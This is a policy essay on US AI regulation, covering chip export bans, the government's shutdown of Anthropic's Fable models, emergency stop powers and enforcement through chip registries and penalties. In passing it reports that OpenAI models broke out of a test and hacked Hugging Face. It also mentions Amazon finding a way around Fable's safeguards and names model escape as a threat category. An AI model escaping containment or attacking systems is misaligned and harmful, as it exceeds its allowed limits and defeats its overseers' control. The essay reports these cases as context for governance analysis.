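Mast proposes giving Congress a formal role in each sale. He introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 the next month, according to Roll Call (2026). In June he offered a version of it for the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) combines a fixed ban with a review of individual licences.

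The ban depends mainly on a measure called total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. A Blackwell B200 does about 4,500 trillion and scores 36,000. BIS would have to refuse licences to export chips scoring 21,000 or more to China, Russia and several other countries. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the limit would fall to 4,800, so Nvidia could not avoid it by designing a new chip that scores just under 21,000. Like a compute threshold, these limits would leave officials little discretion.

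Less powerful chips such as the H200 would go through the review. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed conditions and several certifications. In one, the government would certify that it had no information that the buyer supported its own country's military, even indirectly. An official would find it hard to sign that certification for a sale to Tencent. The certifications might therefore prevent more questionable sales than any vote in Congress, though nobody outside Congress could easily challenge a false certification.

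Congress could stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The president could veto the resolution, however, and he would usually support a licence that his own officials had proposed. Mast modelled this process on the one for arms sales, which Congress has never blocked with such a resolution. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

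Laura Loomer, a conservative activist and critic of the bill, warned that under it a Democratic House could approve sales to China or obstruct Trump's restrictions, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The June text would not let Congress approve a sale that BIS had refused, or let the House block a sale on its own.

Informal influence is a more realistic danger. The government customarily waits for the leaders of the relevant committees to clear an arms sale before formally notifying Congress, which gives each of them something close to a veto. In 2024 a jury convicted Robert Menendez, a former chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, of taking bribes in a scheme that included using his position to help Egypt obtain American military aid and weapons. If BIS adopted the same custom for chips, chipmakers would also have to satisfy the committee leaders.

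The bill also does little for an exporter that officials treat unfairly. BIS would have to justify approvals to the committees, but not refusals or delays, so a secretary could approve one company's sale and ignore a competitor's application without telling Congress about it. Requiring BIS to report every application and how long it has been pending would fix this.

Another provision would cancel existing licences and block new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The June text sets no deadline for that strategy. The commerce secretary could extend the freeze by never finishing the strategy, or end it within weeks by sending a cursory one.

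A drawback of a fixed ban is that Congress may be slow to correct it. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons after reports that American companies had helped China's rocket programme. Foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts. Congress did not let the president reverse the change until the defence bill for 2013. The June text partly addresses this problem by letting BIS adjust the technical limits, but BIS must wait until two years after it submits the strategy and needs a majority vote of the departments.

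Companies can lobby Congress as well as the Commerce Department. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, helped get an earlier measure removed from the defence bill. The measure would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored both that measure and the Senate version of AI OVERWATCH, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

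This year's bill has got further. In early December 2026, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include AI OVERWATCH and two other chip measures in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass it. The White House had contributed language on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

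Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. It is also unclear whether Congress would keep the power to block individual sales. Banks's summary of his Senate version, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), mentions certifications and a ban on blanket approvals, but no joint resolution. Dropping the resolution would make little difference, since a president could veto it. Dropping the requirement to send each application to the committees would matter more, because Congress and the public would again have to wait for a chairman willing to release the records.

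## Orders to stop a model or project already under way

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers, which cover more than chips, to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest AI models three days after their release. A permit law would need stop orders too, because a developer may break its permit conditions or discover during a training run that its model is more dangerous than expected. A stop order, like a decision on release, comes after the company has spent its money, so it gives officials more power over the company than refusing a training permit does.

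Suppose a training run costs $400 million and the finished model would be worth $500 million to the developer. If an official refuses the permit, the developer keeps its $400 million and loses an expected profit of $100 million. If the official instead stops the run when three quarters of the money is gone, the developer loses a $500 million model that it could have finished for another $100 million. In general:

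Loss from a permanent stop = V − (1 − s) × C

Suppose a finished model would be worth $500 million and training it costs $400 million in total. If an official stops the project for good, the developer loses the value of the model minus the training costs it has not yet paid. That loss is $100 million before the run starts, $400 million when three quarters of the budget has been spent, and $500 million when the model is ready. The developer would give up as much as that to continue, so the official can demand more as the spending proceeds. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A short halt does much less damage, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. But a saved copy is worth little if the official never lets the developer resume.

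### The voluntary review order of June 2

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing powerful models. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the system covered. The government would have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and officials would choose together. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

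On licensing, the order provides only that nothing in its section on model testing authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could impose a licence under export law without breaching the order. A third clause prevents companies from enforcing the order in court.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic,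 told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's directive arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline, though a law-firm article on Mondaq treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed to comply with the directive.

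In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence "until further notice" to give the models to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

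On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the letter, and Fable became available again the next day.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies that export chip technology to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce could therefore shut down a model already on sale without consulting the departments that review chip exports.

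The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet restricted the nationals of every foreign country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on those answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Officials also could not rely on the AI Diffusion Rule, which had covered model weights but had been rescinded.

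Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials say Amazon's report was the latest of several problems. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* describes a dispute that began weeks earlier, when Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organizations that would receive early access to Mythos. Officials approved the list, then learned that about 50 other organizations already had access. Officials told reporters that Anthropic took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company suspected of ties to China. The Defense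 Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted export controls, while others in the administration urged caution.

These are legitimate security concerns. A government that thinks a hostile state may be using an advanced hacking tool has good reason to act before it is certain. A person close to Anthropic disputes part of the story, saying the company did not withhold any partner's name and quickly cut off the South Korean firm.

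Anthropic also has a stake in how it describes Amazon's report. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the safeguard problem narrow and said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. After further tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

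If Anthropic's tests are right, the report did not justify treating Fable differently from other companies' models, though the concern about who had access to Mythos would remain. An administration official gave Axios a different reason, that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. This would be a reasonable rule if the government published the level and tested every model against it, but as of June it had done neither.

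Some officials talked more about Anthropic's behaviour than about its models. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that one senior official complained about how the company had reacted to the government's concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously. A careless attitude is relevant if it makes the company likely to mishandle a dangerous model. But officials may also call a company careless because it disagrees with them, so they should have to name the precaution it failed to take.

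### What remains unknown about the motive

Anthropic was already in court with the government. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* dates the label to February and notes that it made some people suspect the government was singling Anthropic out again.

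The dispute shows that some officials had a reason to dislike Anthropic, but not that they acted on it. Commerce restored the models within three weeks, which would be a mild punishment for a company that officials saw as a serious enemy. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But that was a request made before release, whereas Anthropic received an order after releasing its models.

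Soon after the shutdown, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nearly all the public evidence was secondhand and much of it came from people with an interest in the outcome. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said only that the decision was not based on a phone call. An essay from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that officials may have had a real safety concern and used export law because they had no better tool. That seems the most likely explanation, but the government could have written the same letter to punish a critic.

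The terms of the settlement are also hard to judge. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. These promises all concern AI security, and Anthropic says some of them continue earlier work. But they go well beyond the flaw Amazon found, and the company made them after losing its main product. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a description that could fit almost any concession.

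The shutdown also changed the voluntary review system for other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they do not follow the process in the June order. If a developer may lose its product for declining a voluntary review, the review is in effect a required approval, but without the criteria, deadline or right of appeal that a permit law could provide.

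### The offshore wind orders

The Trump administration had already used stop orders against offshore wind farms, and those cases show what happens when companies challenge such orders in court. The Interior Department leases the seabed and approves construction. All the projects below had federal approval before the department stopped them.

| Project | Date of order | Reason given | How the halt ended | Days |
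|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind | April 16, 2025 | Rushed approval under President Biden | Government lifted it after talks | 33 |
| Revolution Wind | August 22, 2025 | Mainly national security | Injunction | 31 |
| Revolution Wind | December 22, 2025 | National security, including radar interference | Injunction | 21 |
| Empire Wind | December 22, 2025 | Same | Injunction | 24 |
| Coastal Virginia | December 22, 2025 | Same | Injunction | 25 |
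| Vineyard Wind | December 22, 2025 | Same | Injunction | 36 |
| Sunrise Wind | December 22, 2025 | Same | Injunction | 42 |

Empire Wind, a wind farm off New York, was about 30% complete when the federal government ordered work to stop in April 2025. Its owner, the Norwegian energy company Equinor, said the halt cost it about $50 million a week, or roughly $236 million over 33 days. In May, Equinor warned that it might have to abandon the project within days. The government lifted the order after talks with Governor Kathy Hochul, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said he was encouraged by her willingness to move forward on gas pipeline capacity. Hochul denied that she had made a deal. That November, New York approved a gas pipeline that it had previously rejected.

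If the government lifted the order in exchange for pipelines, the order had little to do with whether Biden's officials had properly reviewed the wind farm. Any such deal may not have protected the project for long, since the December order stopped Empire Wind again seven months later. By then it was more than 60% complete, and Equinor told a court that it would probably have to cancel the project if work did not resume by January 16. A judge let work resume on January 15.

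Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island, was about 80% complete when the federal government first stopped it in August 2025. Officials cited national security but did not say what the danger was. The delay cost the project more than $2 million a day. Judge Royce Lamberth, whom President Reagan had appointed, let construction resume in September after finding that the developer would probably win its case.

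In December the government relied on classified Pentagon reports to stop five wind projects at once, initially for 90 days. Wind turbines can interfere with radar, but the danger would come mostly from turning blades, so Interior weakened its case by letting finished turbines keep producing power. In the Virginia case, Judge Jamar Walker observed that the government's concerns were about operating the turbines, not building them. All five developers won preliminary injunctions.

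Judges were willing to question a security claim when a company had an approved project and mounting losses. But even the fastest injunction took three weeks. A wind farm can operate for decades, so it may recover from such a delay more easily than an AI model can. Like chip exporters, an AI developer stopped under export law would also have fewer grounds to sue.

### Three bills that would create a stop power

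A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating by October 2026 would let the government stop a model only if it showed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to The News International, the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could apply for an order, and only a federal district judge in Washington could grant it. No other department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

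A regulated company wrote these terms a few months after the government shut down its main product, so they are likely to favour developers. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's report is accurate, Fable would have stayed online under these terms. The threshold might also protect models that the public would want stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Lawyers could have argued for weeks over whether that incident created an imminent threat of $1 billion in damage.

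Requiring a judge's consent protects developers from a vindictive official, but making Commerce the only applicant lets the secretary protect a friend by doing nothing. Under the draft, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent threat. The News International says Commerce could then go to court, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* says it would have to. A duty to apply would be much better. Congress could also let a second official apply if Commerce did not. The risk of abuse would be small because a judge would still decide.

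The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Their broader discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), defines catastrophic risk with nearly the same numbers as Anthropic's draft, but the risk need only be "foreseeable and material", not imminent. It counts safeguards as acceptable if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If a stop power used these definitions, officials could act before a threat became urgent. They would also have to judge how much good a model would do, and might value an ally's model more highly than a critic's.

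A bipartisan group introduced the third bill in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considered capable of causing "catastrophic harm". A department can act faster than a court, which matters if a model is already breaking into computers. But "capable of" is a low standard that might cover every leading developer's models, and the secretary could then choose which developers to pursue.

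### An emergency halt that expires

Congress could let an official order a short halt that ends automatically unless a judge extends it. The official could then act at once, and a judge could still prevent abuse.

The case for this can be put in numbers. Suppose a halt costs the developer L a day for d days, and would prevent a disaster costing H if the danger is real. The halt is worth its cost if the probability of a real danger is greater than:

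p = d × L / H

If a cluster costs $4.8 million a day, as in the earlier example of a delayed permit, a seven-day halt costs $33.6 million. Halting to prevent a $1 billion disaster is then worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 3.4%. A 90-day halt costs $432 million, so the chance would have to exceed 43%. Switching off a popular model would cost more because its users would lose too, while a worse disaster would justify acting on weaker evidence. In either case, officials should need stronger evidence for a longer halt.

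A halt order could have two stages. First, a named official would sign the order and state in writing which listed harm the model threatened, the evidence for that threat, and what the developer had to do to get the halt lifted. This order would last seven days. To extend it, the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was probably real, and the judge would have to hear from the developer before ruling. The judge could extend the halt for 30 days at a time. If the judge had not ruled by the seventh day, the developer could resume, unless the judge needed a few more days to study classified evidence.

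Because the order would expire automatically, delay would work against the government. In the wind cases, the developers had to prepare lawsuits while their losses grew. Under a seven-day order, a developer that refused an improper demand would risk losing about $34 million from idle chips, rather than the value of the whole model.

The US Clean Air Act already allows a similar order. The Environmental Protection Agency can order a polluter to stop if waiting for a court would endanger the public, but the order expires after 60 days unless the agency has gone to court. Sixty days would be much too long for AI, but the same arrangement could work with a shorter limit.

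Officials would be tempted to renew a short order repeatedly. The Securities and Exchange Commission once had the power to suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days, and it used a series of such orders to keep one company's shares suspended for more than a year. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. An AI law should explicitly require new evidence to renew an emergency halt or to impose a second one on the same model.

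The order should also be as narrow as the danger allows. For a training run, the developer could save the latest copy of the model, lock it away and use the chips for something else. For a released model, blocking one ability or one group of users might be enough. Officials should have to explain why they have not stopped other models that can do the same thing. If the two sides settle, they should file the whole agreement with the judge, who could strike out any promise unrelated to the danger, such as one about a pipeline.

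These limits would do little if officials could avoid them by sending another export letter. Congress would have to bar anyone from using export law to stop Americans from using a model, or to stop foreigners inside the country from using it without access to its weights. Anthropic's draft goes further and forbids every other kind of suspension. Congress could adopt that clause and still reject the draft's very high threshold of harm.

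## Enforcement at home and across borders

Officials who want to help a developer can avoid finding out that it trained without a permit or waiver, instead of granting it one. This favour is hard to challenge because nobody has to sign anything. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to act against a violation, since the agency must choose how to spend its time and money. A permit law therefore needs ways of discovering violations that do not depend on one official's willingness to look.

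The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows how hard it is to tell a favour from ordinary caution. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed Commerce Department investigators to ask about the case. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export bureau, had authorised him to contact them, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. The investigators refused to meet him, and Kessler told them to follow the rules strictly. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* adds that the investigators had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the investigation, and that Commerce reportedly did not act on other agencies' proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

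A Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers, and no public evidence shows that Nvidia caused the delay in listing it. But if the 30-day deadline for voting on a listing had started when any department proposed one, rather than when the committee's chair circulated the proposal, officials would at least have had to make a dated decision.

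### Checks that do not depend on one official

A developer training a very large model has to deal with chipmakers, power companies and often a cloud provider. Each of them has records that a regulator can compare with the developer's own.

| Check | What it can show | Who else might notice a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who owns enough chips for a large run | Chipmakers, server makers and customs officers |
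| Data-centre power | Where a large cluster is running | Power companies, satellite firms and journalists |
| Cloud records | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | The cloud provider and its auditors |
| Inspections | Whether the chips and the records match | Few people, unless inspectors must file a report |
| Whistleblowers | What the developer trained and what it hid | Anyone the employee may lawfully tell |

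Power use is the hardest of these to keep from the public. Assume that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking:

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

An official could ignore a data center that uses more power than 100,000 average American homes, but could not stop reporters from asking what it was for. The regulator could not tell from power use whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions, so it would still need the developer's or cloud provider's records.

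Chip sales are also easy to track at first. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If sellers and buyers both reported each transfer, a single official could not hide a sale by discarding one report.

Inspections give officials more choice, because someone decides where to send the inspectors. Random selection removes most of that choice. If a fraction f of the chips in a data centre do not match the registry, an inspector who checks n randomly chosen chips will find at least one with probability:

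1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are wrong, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding one, even in a cluster of 100,000. A second agency could repeat a check this small. Belfield also describes remote checks in which an auditor sends random chips a cryptographic challenge. A chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared work, but the auditor does not learn what that work is, so it has fewer company secrets to misuse.

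Whistleblowers who can report only to the permit agency depend on its head to listen. If the law also lets them report to an inspector general and to both parties' leaders on a congressional committee, they can get past one unwilling official.

Congress could go further and copy the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The Justice Department can take over the case, but if it declines, the whistleblower can usually continue alone. The suit is over the government's loss, so the whistleblower does not have to show a personal injury, a requirement that would defeat most citizens who challenged an AI permit. The department can still ask a judge to dismiss the case, and judges nearly always agree. Some judges also think that such suits take executive power away from the president, an argument that *Trump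 v. Slaughter* may have strengthened.

### Training outside large clusters

Many of these checks work best if a large training run needs a large cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tested this with a simulation and found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware spread over many smaller sites. This would cost considerably more than ordinary training, so companies have little commercial reason to do it now, but a strict permit law might give them a reason.

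The simulation extrapolates from published experiments much smaller than a frontier run, so it is better evidence that such runs are feasible than of how good the resulting models would be. Rahman works at MIRI, the nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. His results are somewhat more credible because they expose a weakness in a treaty that his own colleagues drafted.

Rahman concludes that existing technical countermeasures are not enough alone. He recommends combining a chip registry and limits on unregistered hardware with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work, and expects this to make large training runs detectable again. That seems plausible for most companies, which would need many chips and many employees who kept quiet to hide a run, but nobody has tried the combination against a determined government.

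Outsiders can see a 140-megawatt data centre, but they usually cannot check an informant's tip or an intelligence report about a small one. The more enforcement relies on such evidence, the more it depends on whom officials choose to investigate, which leaves it more open to political pressure. A regulator that wants to search smaller sites should first have to show a judge its reasons, as the police do.

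### Fines, chips and prison

A company that expects to gain G from an illegal run has a financial reason to obey the law only if:

d × e × P > G

The expected penalty for an illegal training run is d × e × P, where d is the chance that someone detects the run, e is the chance that officials then impose the penalty, and P is its size. Suppose an illegal model is worth $500 million, the penalty is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 80%. If officials would punish an ordinary developer 90% of the time, that developer faces an expected penalty of $720 million and should apply for a permit. If they would punish the president's friend only 20% of the time, the friend faces $160 million and still profits by breaking the law. Doubling the penalty raises this only to $320 million. Congress cannot fix selective enforcement with harsher penalties, because they mostly deter companies that already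 expect to be punished.

Fines are the most credible penalty for ordinary violations, because officials can match them to the offence and a wrongly fined company can get its money back. However, a rich developer may simply pay.

Losing access to chips would hurt a frontier developer more. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they soon go out of date, so a company that could not buy new ones would fall behind. But it would keep the chips it already had, and might finish the illegal training run before the penalty did much damage. Domestic chip sales need no licence, so Congress would also have to create a power to cut them off. That power would be open to abuse because an official could use it without first convincing a jury.

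A penalty can also be too severe for a government to keep in place. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then announced that he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business, and by July the department had lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, $400 million in escrow and new management. If an American AI developer with military contracts lost access to its chips, even more people in government would ask for that access to be restored.

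Prison is the hardest penalty to impose unfairly, since prosecutors must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Even so, a criminal investigation can damage a company long before trial, and a president can pardon an ally afterward. The threat of prison is credible for deliberate smuggling. The Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times, and Tom's Hardware reports that one man accused of smuggling chips worth over $300 million faces up to 20 years. The threat is less credible for an executive whose engineers counted operations in a debatable way. A permit law could reserve prison for people who knowingly hide a training run or lie to inspectors, and rely on fines for other violations.

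### Renting chips abroad

An American developer could try to avoid needing a training permit by renting chips in another country while its engineers stayed in California. Courts presume that American statutes apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The law should therefore explicitly cover every training run by an American company or its affiliates, wherever the chips are. Foreign developers are harder to regulate, and so far the United States has mostly tried to control them by limiting their access to chips.

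Renting has given Chinese companies access to AI chips abroad. In October 2023 Commerce barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

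On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, released an interim rule to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip performance. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres. It also treats a data centre's refusal to provide enough information about its customers as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

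The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each does 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 386 days, so the rule should cover any rental large enough for frontier training in a reasonable time. It also covers much smaller customers, and BIS will review their suppliers' applications case by case. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is needed if an unrestricted customer uses the chips to train models for a restricted company.

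The rule gives officials several ways to treat companies differently. They can privately tell one company that it needs a licence, as they did with Anthropic. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, but the rule does not specifically define "significant" for this purpose, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An official could also create problems for a data centre by delaying an answer to its application past the 90 days.

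The rule also affects past conduct. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. It now says that the 2023 rule already applied when, for example, a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips, and it encourages violators to report themselves. If BIS is right, some companies broke the law for three years while doing business fairly openly, and officials can choose which of them to punish. It would be fairer to penalise only conduct after November 2026, except where a company had hidden its customers.

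WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule, partly because BIS had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to expand its powers over remote access. BIS's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

None of this stops an American developer from training abroad. In the five countries where the rule adds a general licence requirement, including Malaysia and Brazil, recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. These list the buyer, its ultimate parent, the product, the quantity and the destination. A training regulator could use the same reports to find American clusters overseas. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their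 chip imports and power use. This would give the regulator a second record, from a government the White House does not control.

### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU avoids part of this problem by regulating whoever sells a model in Europe, regardless of where the training took place. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that they will pass it. They may argue that their model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The EU's leverage is access to its market, so it has little power over a company that keeps a model for its own use outside Europe.

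Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to:

3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Below €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is a fixed €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could lose 30% of it. A fined company can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

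The Commission's AI Office does most of this work, but it is part of the Commission's digital policy department, not an independent agency. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which protects the office from, say, a French minister who wants to help a French developer. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so its leaders may have to weigh a fine on an American developer against tariffs on European cars. If they decide not to act, no national regulator can enforce the duties on general-purpose models instead. A separate agency would be better protected, though EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission may give it.

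American officials have already pressed the Commission over its technology rules. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. That August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States.

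A competition case against Google shows how such pressure can work inside the Commission. In September 2025 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up a planned fine because of the tariff negotiations. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. The Commission also published the AI code and kept to the August 2025 start date for the duties on general-purpose models, although dozens of European companies had asked for a delay. The pressure has not fully worked, but developers have reason to think that an American president may help them resist a fine.

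### Certifying whole countries

Belfield proposes using access to chips to spread regulation to other countries. An International AI Agency would set standards for national regulators, monitor compliance and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Under a second agreement, member states would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had certified as compliant. This would make it harder for a country to become what he calls a compute haven, attracting developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money. A country that lost its certification could regain it by complying again.

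He acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, could antagonise China, and would divide the world by allowing only some states to have advanced chips. He thinks the agency would be more likely to begin with American allies than with China.

If the agreement worked, published standards would replace some of the bargaining over chip exports. But as Belfield describes it, the agreement forbids sales to countries that fail certification without requiring sales to countries that pass. An American president could no longer reward a friendly government that had no safety rules by selling it chips, but could still punish a certified one by withholding them. To prevent that too, the agreement would have to list the only grounds on which suppliers could refuse a certified country.

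MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes halting most frontier AI development, possibly for decades.

| | Belfield's scheme | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make frontier training safe and share its benefits | Stop progress towards superintelligence |
| Compute limit | Scrutiny from about 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | Approval from 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24 |
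| First members | Probably the United States and its allies | The United States and China |
| Main penalty | No advanced chips | Sanctions, then stronger action to disrupt the project |

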